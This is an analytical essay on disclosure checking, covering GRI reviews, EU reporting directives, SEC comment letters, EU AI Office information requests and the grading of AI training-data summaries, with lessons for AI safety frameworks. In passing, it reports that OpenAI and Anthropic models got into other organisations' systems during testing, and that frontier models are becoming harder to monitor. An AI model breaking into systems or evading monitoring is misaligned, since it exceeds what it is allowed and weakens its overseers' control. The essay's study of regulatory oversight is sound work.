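Readers who can't trust individual figures might still learn something from a ranking if every company exaggerates to a similar degree. In *Is sustainability performance comparable?*, Boiral and Henri (2015) tested whether readers could build such a ranking from reports with the highest grade. They made a spreadsheet of each company's answers to 92 indicators, using the 12 mining reports in the same 2007 sample, for 1,104 entries in all. Two coders then checked whether the companies' answers could be compared on each indicator, and found that they couldn't on any of the 92.

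Fewer than half of the indicators are purely quantitative, and for those, companies often answered a slightly different question. For instance, GRI asks what share of spending goes to local suppliers. Newmont gave a percentage, but Anglo American gave an amount in billions of dollars for one of its subsidiaries, and Rio Tinto gave its total purchases and number of suppliers worldwide. Only six of the 12 companies gave any information on shipments of hazardous waste, and they mostly wrote that they shipped almost none.

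Boiral and Henri's verdict seems too harsh for some indicators. One of their examples is water, which the companies measured in thousands of kilolitres, megalitres, cubic metres and billions of litres. Those units are easy to convert. In millions of cubic metres, Rio Tinto reported 785, Newmont 545, Anglo American 251, BHP Billiton 162 and AngloGold 60. The harder problem is that BHP Billiton's figure covers only "high-quality" water, Rio Tinto's is for water withdrawn and Anglo American's is for water consumed. A mine that recycles its water can have very different numbers for each. Converting the units doesn't fix that, and someone checking only that a water figure is present has no reason to object.

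Nine of the 12 reports had the "+". Boiral and Henri saw no sign that these nine were more complete or rigorous than the other three, though they add that their study did not focus on this question. Three reports is also a small group to compare against.

The letters may have carried some information about the companies. A study announced through 3BL Media, which distributes companies' press releases, found that companies at levels A and B had higher sustainability ratings than other companies using GRI, especially for governance. It is hard to know how much the letters showed, because the firms that produce such ratings draw on the companies' own reports and often disagree with each other. A company with enough staff to cover every indicator may also have enough staff to satisfy its raters.

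These studies are better evidence about GRI's scheme than about completeness checks in general. GRI let companies grade themselves, made its check optional and covered only a sample of the indicators. A regulator that checked every item against a list and had the power to send a report back could surely have caught most of the missing breakdowns that Catalyst found. It would not have caught the missing lawsuit at Red Dog, because a checker has to know about a lawsuit to notice that a company left it out.

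### What GRI checks now

GRI abolished the letters in the 2013 edition of its guidelines. According to BSR, most reporting companies felt that the levels had turned reporting into box-ticking and that some companies reported on matters of little relevance to their business just to get a higher letter. GRI also dropped the "+", and it now recommends outside assurance without requiring it.

GRI still reviews reports, more than 500 a year, but it is now much more explicit about what a review covers. Companies that use its *Content Index Service* submit a near-final version and get a first round of comments within about eight working days. In the basic version of the service, staff check whether the index follows the prescribed layout, includes all the compulsory disclosures and gives proper reasons for omissions. For a small sample of disclosures, they also check that the titles are correct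 and that readers can reach the information. In the more extensive version, they use a larger sample and also consider whether the company meets the requirements of each disclosure.

In the methodology for these services, GRI (2024) says that its staff do not verify the quality or trustworthiness of the information, the process by which the company prepared it, or even whether the company has followed GRI's own standards. GRI does not allow companies in the programme to write that it has "certified", "verified" or "rated" their report, and its *Website Terms of Use* (2025) repeat that it does not certify or verify reports.

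A company that completes the service still gets a "Service Mark" for its index. To complete it, the company must make every correction that GRI classes as a requirement, so every marked index the public sees has passed. The corrections probably make the index easier to use, but readers can't tell what was missing from the draft or whether the company had tried to leave it out.

### The EU's existence check

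GRI's scheme was voluntary. In 2014 the EU passed the Non-Financial Reporting Directive, which made reporting compulsory for listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, starting with the 2017 financial year. Each company had to publish a statement describing its policies on the environment, its staff, human rights and corruption, the results of those policies and the main risks in these areas. A company without a policy could explain why it had none. Companies could follow GRI's guidelines, another framework or none.

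The directive required auditors to check only that the company had provided the statement. This existence check is the weakest kind, and a company could pass it with two pages that only described its good intentions.

Governments could require more when they wrote the directive into national law, and some did. Germany required auditors to check only that the statement existed, but a company's supervisory board also had to examine the content. In the United Kingdom, then an EU member, the statement was part of a report that auditors already had to check for consistency with the financial accounts. Italy and Spain required independent verification of the content, as did France for companies above a certain size.

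A comparison of Italian and German reports would be hard to interpret as a test of these differences, because the two countries also differ in their industries, unions, courts and earlier reporting rules. Earlier rules varied in other countries too, and France, for instance, had required sustainability reporting from large companies for years before the directive. An Italian assurer could also test a report only against the framework the company had picked.

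### Companies changed, whatever readers learned

The best evidence on the directive comes from *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022), which compared EU companies covered by the directive with similar companies in the United States, which had no such law. After the directive passed, the EU companies increased their corporate social responsibility (CSR) activities, such as environmental programmes and workplace policies. The increase was concentrated among the companies that the directive was likely to affect most.

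Unlike the studies of GRI, this design has a control group. But it tests the effect of requiring companies to report, not the effect of checking their reports, because all the EU companies had to report and none of the American ones did. Data on CSR activities also come partly from what companies publish, so some of the increase could reflect companies starting to report what they were already doing.

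Companies began to increase their sustainability activities before the directive took effect, when no reader had yet seen a compulsory statement. One likely reason is that a company that must soon describe its human rights policy has a motive to adopt one. Another is that a company has to count its injuries before it can publish the number, and managers who see the count for the first time may find it too high. Neither reason depends on anyone reading or believing the statement.

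A duty to report can therefore improve companies without making any single report informative. Suppose that 50% of companies have an adequate safety policy before a law passes and 65% have one afterwards (the figures are invented). A reader who knows about the law should now be 65% confident that a typical company has an adequate policy. If companies with and without adequate policies publish much the same statement, reading one doesn't change that figure.

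An average can also hide companies that did nothing. If a company's investors, customers and staff don't care about its human rights record, it has little reason to adopt a policy for the sake of a statement they won't read, and an auditor who only confirms that the statement exists gives it no further reason. The largest AI developers are under more scrutiny. Having to publish a framework may well make them more careful, and writing down a threshold for dangerous capabilities could force an argument inside the company that would otherwise never happen. Outsiders would need evidence other than the framework to know whether any of this had happened.

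### From existence to limited assurance

When the European Commission proposed replacing the rules for these statements in 2021, it argued that companies often left out important information and that readers could neither compare the reports nor rely on them. In 2022 the EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which introduced detailed common standards and compulsory limited assurance. The first companies had to apply it to their reports on 2024. Germany missed the deadline for writing it into national law, so for that year German law still required only the old check that a report existed.

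The voluntary reports from the GRI years give some reason to expect little from limited assurance. Of the 13 assured companies in Catalyst's sample, 12 had bought the limited kind, and their claims were hardly more accurate than those of companies without assurance. Nine of the 13 had restricted the work to certain data, in four cases to the environment and workplace safety, so their assurers had not been asked to check claims about human rights, where most of the errors were. These restrictions don't fully explain the result, because the four companies without them averaged only 76% accuracy. The "+" on 19 of Boiral's 23 reports did not prevent the omissions he found either.

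Under the new directive, by contrast, the company can't choose which parts to submit for assurance, and the assurer has to consider how the company decided what to report as well as whether the reported figures look right. The assurer might reasonably ask why a lawsuit over 770 violations was left out. But limited assurance depends largely on spotting odd-looking figures, so it can easily miss an omission. Illinois's audits of AI developers will have a similarly wide scope.

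The EU has since reduced the number of companies that must have their sustainability reports checked. In 2025 it gave companies that had not yet started reporting two more years. Early in 2026 it permanently limited the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The Commission had originally expected the directive to cover about 50,000 companies, and the new thresholds exempt more than four-fifths of them. The remaining companies will still need limited assurance, but the EU has dropped its plan to require reasonable assurance later.

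## What does a regulator add by questioning disclosures it does not verify?

GRI's reviewers checked little more than whether an index pointed to a page. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, doesn't check the facts either, but its staff write to companies to ask about passages in their filings that seem unclear, inconsistent or short of what the rules require. The SEC later publishes these letters, known as comment letters, along with the companies' replies. Researchers have used the comment letters to study what a regulator can achieve by asking questions.

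### From selection to publication

Staff in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance don't read every filing. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, they must give each reporting company some level of review at least once every three years. Reviews followed no fixed schedule before then, according to PwC's *The SEC Filing Review Process*. The Act requires the SEC to consider a company's size, swings in its share price and any major corrections to its past accounts when it schedules reviews. The staff also use their own criteria, which they keep secret.

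The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) describes three levels of review, in which staff read the whole filing, read only the accounts and the passages that explain them, or look at particular issues. Staff concentrate on important statements that seem to break the rules or explain too little. Many reviews end without any comments.

If the staff have comments, they can ask the company to send them more information, correct or add to the filing, or write the next one differently. The letter typically asks for a reply within ten business days. The company answers point by point, and its explanation often settles the matter. If it doesn't, the staff write again. The company can ask them to reconsider at any stage and can take its case up to the division's director. Once all the comments are resolved, the staff send a letter confirming that the review is complete.

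Deloitte's *1.4 Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review* reports that the SEC reviews it covers from 2019 to 2023 took about 48 days on average, and about 77% finished within 60 days. The public cannot read the letters until after a review ends. When the SEC began publishing them in May 2005, the wait after each review was at least 45 days, and the SEC (2011) shortened it to 20 business days from January 2012. Readers therefore have to wait about eleven weeks from the start of an average review to see the letters.

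Staff have more leverage over a company that wants to sell new shares than over one that has only filed an annual report. The company must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus for investors, and can't complete the sale until the SEC declares the statement effective. Ignoring a question about the offering may therefore stop the company from raising the money, while ignoring one about an annual report risks trouble only later.

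When a registration statement is too poor to review, the staff write to the company that they won't start until it fixes the deficiencies. In the SEC's *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018), the division said it intended to publish those letters too. This step is the part of the process most like a form-only check, and it only decides whether the review itself can begin.

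### One exchange

In September 2022 the staff wrote to NIO, a Chinese electric car maker with shares listed in New York, to ask about revenue recognition in one of its segments, meaning when and how the company counted money from customers as income. According to an account by Hudson Labs, a software company, the letter asked for a response within ten business days. NIO asked for more time, which is very common, and sent its full answer about a month later. The staff then wrote that they had completed their review, and the correspondence became public about a month after that.

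The file consists of four documents, two from the SEC staff and two from NIO. A reader learns which accounting judgement the staff questioned, how NIO defended it, and that the staff had no more questions after reading the defence. The closing letter is not an endorsement. The SEC states that a review does not guarantee that a disclosure is complete and accurate, and that the company remains responsible for this.

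A closing letter is weak evidence by itself, because good and bad companies both eventually get one, some by explaining themselves and some by promising to do better next year. The useful part is the correspondence that comes before it.

### Above a form-only check, below verification

Suppose the developer that claimed its model refused 97% of 400 test requests were a listed company and had made the claim in its annual report. A completeness checker would only confirm that the report gave a number. An SEC reviewer who thought the claim mattered to investors might ask whether the company tested the released model or an earlier version. The reviewer might also notice that the company's blog post gives 91% for the same test and ask the company to explain the difference. If the filing called the testing "rigorous", the reviewer could ask the company to explain the word or remove it.

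These questions put the review on the consistency rung of the ladder. According to *SEC Comment Letter Process Insights*, a guide from the consultancy Riveron, staff base most comments on the filing and other public material, such as press releases, analyst calls and the company's website. They sometimes go beyond consistency checks by asking for internal documents, including the calculations behind a figure, or by considering whistleblower tips and reports from the body that inspects auditors. Tips and inspection reports come from people the company doesn't control, so using them is a modest form of verification. Internal documents are a weaker test because the company chooses and sends them.

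If employees had left failures out of the count, the review would probably not reveal it. The company would answer that it tested the released model, that the 91% came from an older version, and that "rigorous" meant 400 requests. Those answers could all be true even though the 97% was wrong.

A regulator's questions can make it harder for a company to be vague. In Kartik's model of costly lying, a sender with a score of 31 can say "between 30 and 100" without penalty. If a regulator then asks where in that range the score lies, the company must either give a number it may later regret or leave a record of having avoided the question.

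The absence of a letter is also informative, though less than it seems. Suppose a reader is 60% confident that a company's disclosure is sound, and that staff send comments on 30% of the sound disclosures they review and 60% of the unsound ones (both rates are made up). If the reader knows that staff reviewed the disclosure and had no comments, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.4, and confidence rises to 72%. But the SEC doesn't announce its reviews in advance. If it reviews one company in three each year, a year without a letter should raise confidence only to 63%. After three years without a letter, the reader can be sure that staff reviewed the company, though perhaps only on one issue.

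### Do the questions change what companies write?

*The SEC Filing Review Process* (Cunningham and Leidner, 2022) surveys research on what prompts SEC comment letters and what follows from them. The most direct evidence on disclosure comes from *SEC Comment Letters and Firm Disclosure* (Bozanic, Dietrich and Johnson, 2017), which found that after companies received a letter, their disclosure improved and the gap between what insiders and outside investors know narrowed.

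It is hard to be sure how much of the improvement the letters caused. The staff choose companies partly because something looks wrong, and a company with an unusually poor filing one year will often write a more ordinary one the next, even without a letter. But the improvement was weaker when companies obtained confidential treatment, which lets them keep some information out of public view. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from outsiders being able to read the answers, since secrecy should have made little difference if the companies were simply returning to normal. Another possible explanation is that companies with more to hide are more likely to ask for confidentiality and less likely to improve.

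Companies also learn from letters to other companies. In *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) studied companies that had received no SEC letter about the section of their annual report that lists the risks they face. These companies changed the section's wording more the following year if the SEC had questioned the industry leader, a close rival or many others in the industry about theirs.

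This is encouraging for a regulator with few staff, since one letter can lead companies that didn't receive it to change their filings. The result is also evidence against the idea that only companies with poor filings change. But a company that rewrites its risk disclosures after a rival gets a letter may be giving readers more facts, or it may be copying the phrases that satisfied the regulator's staff. If the whole industry copies them, readers can't use the new wording to tell one company from another.

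SEC staff had sent companies comments privately for years before the agency began publishing the letters, and the change gave researchers a chance to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the review. *The Effect of Enforcement Transparency* (Duro, Heese and Ormazabal, 2019) compares how share prices responded to quarterly earnings after reviews in the private and public periods. Prices responded more strongly once the letters were public. The usual interpretation is that investors trusted the earnings figures more, because companies have more reason to fix problems, and staff have more reason to ask good questions, when they know outsiders will read the letters.

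Large American companies had their first compulsory audits of internal controls at about the same time, which could also have made earnings more believable. Still, this study comes closest to addressing what matters for AI regulators, which is whether to publish their questions.

Publishing the letters doesn't mean that people read them promptly. Dechow, Lawrence and Ryans (2016), in *SEC Comment Letters and Insider Sales*, found that executives and other insiders sold unusually large amounts of their own companies' shares shortly before the SEC released letters about revenue recognition. Prices fell only slightly when the letters came out, then drifted down. Insiders apparently thought that the letters contained bad news, and investors were slow to notice. The sales are some evidence that the letters are informative, since insiders had money at stake and knew what was in them. The delay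 before release also puts other shareholders at a disadvantage, because insiders know about the SEC's questions weeks before they do.

### The penalties behind the questions

Every company in these studies was already liable for false statements and had audited accounts. The studies can compare companies that received a question with companies that didn't, or private letters with public ones, but none includes companies that were questioned and faced no serious penalty for a false answer. They measure what questions add to existing liability, so a regulator who adopts the questions without the liability may benefit less.

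Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For other filings, they must generally prove intent or serious recklessness. The SEC can also bring its own cases, prosecutors can charge people who lie to SEC staff, and chief executives must personally certify periodic reports.

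California's good-faith exception would probably protect a developer whose faulty scoring script produced the 97%. If the same figure appeared in a registration statement, good faith would not excuse the company itself. The company could also owe far more. If it sold $20 billion of shares and the price fell by 10% because the truth came out, investors could claim up to $2 billion, which is 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for a violation.

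Securities law is weaker than that comparison suggests in one respect. A misstatement has to matter to a reasonable investor to create liability, and a false claim that a model refuses dangerous requests may not affect the share price until something goes wrong. Companies can also phrase their claims as opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. A company that says "We believe our safeguards are adequate" therefore takes fairly little legal risk if it has tested them, and much more if it hasn't.

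Companies can make a similar mistake in risk warnings. In 2021 the educational publisher Pearson paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that it had described a data breach as a possibility after hackers had already stolen student records. An AI developer could do the same. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during testing in the summer of 2026. A filing that mentioned such events only as a possibility would invite a question from SEC staff, and perhaps a lawsuit.

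The audit is less help with safety claims. Auditors test the accounts and read the rest of an annual report mainly for conflicts with the accounts. The audit covered the revenue figures that the staff asked NIO about, but an audit would not cover a model's refusal rate.

### AI safety statements reach the SEC

Big listed companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft have long described AI risks in their annual reports. Anthropic's planned share offering brings a specialised AI developer into the same disclosure system. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the standard registration statement for a first public offering, giving it the option to go public once the SEC completed its review.

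An amended version from November contains a statement typical of frontier AI frameworks. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In the filing, Anthropic says it has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it has observed from current ones.

On the company's website, that sentence would be subject to California's ban on false statements, but no one would be assigned to read it. In the S-1, SEC staff can review it, and they could ask what observations would have counted or how the company arrived at its expectation. But they would ask on behalf of investors. The SEC doesn't judge the merits of an offering, and if the filing describes a threshold clearly, a reviewer has no particular reason to care whether it is safe. A developer could pass the review by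 fully and accurately describing a very risky policy.

It isn't clear whether SEC staff have asked Anthropic anything about safety. No correspondence about the filing appears to be public as of early December 2026. The SEC releases letters about a registration statement no sooner than 20 business days after declaring it effective, which would explain why. This delay is a weakness for new offerings, because investors buy shares at about the time the statement takes effect and can't read the staff's questions until about four weeks after they have paid.

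Readers can sometimes guess what the staff objected to without seeing the letters. A company that starts with a confidential draft must make it public before it markets the shares, so readers can compare the draft with later versions. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes two analysts, Olga Usvyatsky and Francine McKenna, doing this with the rocket company SpaceX before its letters had come out. The method misses any question that the company resolved without changing the document. It also can't show whether the staff requested a change or the company's lawyers wanted it anyway. Anthropic's statement about the threshold could be either kind of change, or just an update on events since June.

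### The AI Office starts asking

The EU's AI Office can ask model providers for information whether or not they sell shares. Before August 2026 it relied on cooperation. Agence Europe quoted Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, as saying that from that month requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than that suggests. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful models, received extra questions about their additional duties.

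Virkkunen described the subjects two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Most of these topics are also on California's list for frameworks, but a developer in California decides for itself how much to say about each, while a provider in the EU has to satisfy an official.

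She didn't name the recipients, but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. By October she had confirmed, in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms.

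Reports disagree about how many companies received the safety requests. Euractiv reported that they went to a select group and that separate questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, reports that more than 30 companies received questions about safety and security, with copyright questions following later. Euractiv's version seems more likely because, according to Constantin, Virkkunen told the Commission's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models, and there are hardly 30 of those. The Reuters story also gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, but that is the ceiling for prohibited uses of AI. The maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3%.

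Constantin relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over material voluntarily, and that the AI Office judged it insufficient before sending its requests. If that is right, an informed reader found the companies' own accounts inadequate on at least some points. The report doesn't show which points, or whether the documents were vague, incomplete or wrong, and outsiders can't work that out without seeing the AI Office's questions.

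In November, the Commission asked the two companies further questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many safety incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This resembles a second round of comments, in which the staff move from general practice to particular events. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations could open that month.

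### Private questions and published letters

The two systems ask similar kinds of question and treat the public very differently.

| | SEC comment letter | AI Office request |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets questions | Any company that files with the SEC, with a review at least every three years | Providers of general-purpose models, when the Office chooses |
| What staff ask about | Clarity, consistency and compliance with disclosure and accounting rules | Compliance with the AI Act, including security, outside evaluation and monitoring |
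| When outsiders see the question | At least 20 business days after the review ends | No set date; so far, only summaries from officials and the press |
| When outsiders see the answer | At the same time, apart from any confidential parts | No set date |
| What can follow a poor answer | More letters, a corrected filing, a delayed share sale or an enforcement case | A second request, an evaluation of the model, corrective measures or a fine |

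The AI Office has stronger powers to follow up on its questions. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can issue a second request and then fine it. The AI Act also allows fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers, with the same ceiling of 3% of turnover, or €600 million for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. Developers therefore have good reason to answer the Office more carefully than they write for the public.

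But the public doesn't get the answers, and if the evidence from the SEC carries over, the EU is giving up several benefits. A smaller developer can learn about the questions to OpenAI only from Virkkunen's interviews, which makes it harder to improve its own safety document before anyone asks. Researchers can't compare a company's private answers with its public framework. And neither the company nor the Office has to worry that outsiders will find the exchange unimpressive.

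There are sensible reasons to keep a company's answers secret. A detailed answer about how it stops people from stealing its model would help a thief, and a company that expects publication may answer as briefly as its lawyers allow. The SEC grants confidential treatment to sensitive answers and discourages evasive ones with the threat of another letter. But AI developers would most want confidentiality for topics such as security and dangerous capabilities, where readers most need information, and Bozanic and colleagues found that confidentiality weakened the improvement. Even so, the Office could publish its questions and the date on which each review closed without publishing any answers. Other developers could then learn from the questions, which would reveal very little about anyone's security.

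Publishing would also help readers interpret news that the Office has questioned a developer. At present they can infer almost nothing from it. The Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents that were already public, and a developer it has not questioned may be exemplary or may have been talking to the Office privately for months.

The Office can do more than ask questions. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises EU rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on how the Commission evaluates models, appoints independent experts and gets technical access. An evaluation would be full verification, because the Commission would test the model itself. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties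 under the Act now rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about, for example, computing power and test results.

Staffing may be the main limit on the AI Office's questioning. Agence Europe reported that about 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. There is also a legal dispute over what the Office may ask about. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers testing before release, which is when the models got into other organisations' systems. If the lawyers are right, companies could decline to answer the Office's questions about those events without penalty, and its reviewers would have to rely on what the companies volunteer.

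## What do AI training-data summaries reveal when the regulator checks the template?

The AI Office keeps its questions to companies private, but the training-data summaries it checks against its template are public, and outsiders have graded most of the ones they found. Of all AI disclosures, these summaries come closest to a direct test of checking only for completeness, because every company fills in the same form.

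### The form and the grading

The template is a six-page Word document in three parts. In the first, a company identifies itself and the model, and gives the types, rough size, languages and latest collection date of its training data. In the second, it describes where the data came from, under headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data, synthetic (AI-generated) data and other sources. In the third, it explains how it respected rights holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

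Much of the template is free text, and companies have filled in the same boxes very differently. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Office settled for broad ranges instead of precise figures. Even the duty to list the top 10% of scraped domains caused confusion about its scope, according to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

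*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) splits the template into 242 criteria to grade the summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla. They give each summary full, half or no marks on each criterion, then multiply the mark by a weight from 1 to 25 for the criterion's importance.

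Each summary gets one letter grade for transparency and another for usefulness. Transparency is how clearly, completely and consistently the company gives the required information, and usefulness is whether readers can access, understand and act on it. One transparency criterion is whether the company lists the specific versions of the public datasets it used. One usefulness criterion is whether its list of scraped domains is easy to access, so a company would lose marks there if it published the full list in a file nobody could open. An A+ starts at 95%, a C+ at 60%, a C at 50% and a D+ at 40%.

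Transparency is also supposed to cover correctness. But according to AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, the graders assume an entry is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. They check strictly for completeness and a little for consistency, so a company could invent its whole summary and still earn an A+ if the summary was complete and consistent.

### From five summaries to 80

In January 2026 the graders found only five documents to assess. Four were proper summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI, and the fifth was a Microsoft file that looked like one. They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although the duty to publish summaries had applied to new models since August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to publish them for older models. Google and OpenAI told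 reporters that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which named only broad categories such as AI-generated synthetic data.

In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams could fill in the template, well-funded labs could too. They presumed that the large companies were taking advantage of the months before the Commission could fine anyone.

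On 7 August, five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries. By early December the lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, of which the graders had marked 64. All six large developers that had published nothing as of January now have at least one summary. Some of them may have needed more time, but the threat of fines is the likelier explanation.

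The number of missing summaries also rose, from 20 to 46, which is about a third of the expected total on both dates. These counts are rough because the graders call their list preliminary, and some of the models on it may legally share a summary with a related model. The list also leaves out some gaps, since the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot don't appear on the tracker. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries. Even Bria AI, which has some of the best grades, has a newer model on the list.

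| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+, A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A, B+ | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | A+, B+ |
| Bria AI | 2 | B+ | A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| xAI | 2 | C+, C | C |
| Microsoft | 8 | C+ (seven), D | C to F |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C+ (one), C (seven) | D+ |
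| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |

The ten summaries that earned at least a B+ on both grades all came from small developers, most of which release their models openly. The large labs did worse, especially on usefulness. OpenAI's grades did not change across its six summaries, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra.

A low grade does not mean that a company used its data illegally. Small open developers may have little to lose by disclosing. Bria AI trains only on licensed material, so most of the awkward boxes do not apply to it, and the graders leave inapplicable boxes out of the score. A company facing copyright lawsuits takes a legal risk with every source it names. As in models of costly disclosure, a reader who sees a vague summary can infer that the company had something to lose by being precise, but not what it was.

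Microsoft's file for its Phi-4 model shows that a nearly empty form can look good. It scored 87% for the transparency of the document as a whole and 100% for the usefulness of the general information, but 4% for the transparency of the section on public datasets and 0% for the sections on scraped data and users' data. Asked whether it had trained on public data, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The example is harsh because Microsoft never called the file a public summary, and it released Phi-4 before August 2025, so no summary is due yet. Still, an official making an existence check would have accepted the file.

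### Which defects would a form-only check catch?

The August post lists the faults that the graders found repeatedly. Many companies name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that comes out in dated versions, without saying which version they used. A site owner who knew the version could look up whether it includes their pages. A form-only check would not catch this, because the box for dataset names contains a dataset name. The Office could fix the problem by adding a box for the version.

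The missing list of scraped websites is a much clearer failure. The template explicitly requires one, but as of August the graders had found no company that said which sites it scraped. They found no information about domains in the summary from Anthropic, which Reddit sued in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Some companies, including Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers, which site owners need to block them. Even a crude completeness check would catch both omissions.

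A completeness check would do little about vague wording. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content. Both statements are boilerplate, but they complete the required field. xAI's summary for Grok does not mention removing child sexual abuse material, and an official would notice that only with a list of the kinds of illegal content each company should cover.

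Google published single documents for groups of models, under labels such as "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", even where the models differed significantly. A form-only check could catch this, because the template has a field for each model's name and version, but it could not show whether the models' training data differed, which is what matters to a rights holder. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for related models, and these often show important differences. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The omission may be legal if Sol is built on Luna, but an outsider can't easily tell whether Sol is.

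Several summaries were also very hard to find. The law requires companies to publish them in the same context as the model, but the graders found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's almost by accident, on dedicated pages. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. An official could miss this problem because they can ask the company for the link.

A form-only check could not find the most serious omission. In August, none of the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training appeared in any summary the graders read. Some of those lawsuits may be wrong about what the companies used. But, as with the Red Dog mine, an official would have to know about the lawsuits to ask about those sources.

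### Replies from the companies and the Office

The graders asked the four providers of the January summaries to discuss the results. Only the Swiss team behind the Apertus models had replied by the time the graders wrote up their findings. The team accepted the faults and promised to take them into account next time. Its newer summary, for Apertus v1.5, got a B+ for transparency, down from an A for the first, so either the promise did not lead to a better summary or the graders had become stricter.

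The Commission's first public steps dealt mostly with missing information. Virkkunen told Euractiv in late August that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She did not mention any developer that had published a vague form. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission.

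The graders partly blame the template. AI Accountability Lab's *Recommendations* call for more structured questions, fuller guidance on each field, and a central portal where companies would fill in the form and the public could find every summary. With a portal, the Office could check almost automatically that each summary exists, and officials would have more time to read them.

### How much the grades are worth

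The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, and the grades depend on three graders' reading of that phrase. The Act's preamble supports a more relaxed reading, since it calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The graders chose the weights by their own judgement, which is normal for this kind of scoring. They also treat optional boxes as compulsory, to reward companies that volunteer more.

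In the section on scraped data, the criteria for the optional comments box total 100 points, the same as those for the compulsory list of domains. One criterion for the comments box is whether the company gives the addresses of individual works, which the law does not require. A company could therefore do everything the Commission wants and still fall well short of an A. For the first five documents, one person scored and another checked the scores afterwards, and they recorded no disagreement. Having two people score separately would have been a better test.

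The ranking probably depends less on the choice of weights than the letter grades do. Stricter or more lenient weights would change every company's grade, but it is hard to think of a reasonable set that would put Meta above the Swiss AI Initiative.

Training data is also a different subject from safety testing, and even a perfect data summary wouldn't show whether a model will help to make a weapon. Companies have an unusual reason to be vague about data, because a source they name can sue them, so they may be franker about test results. However, data summaries have motivated readers with evidence of their own, such as a publisher whose server logs show which crawlers visited, which claimed refusal rates lack.

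### Three gaps, and California's version

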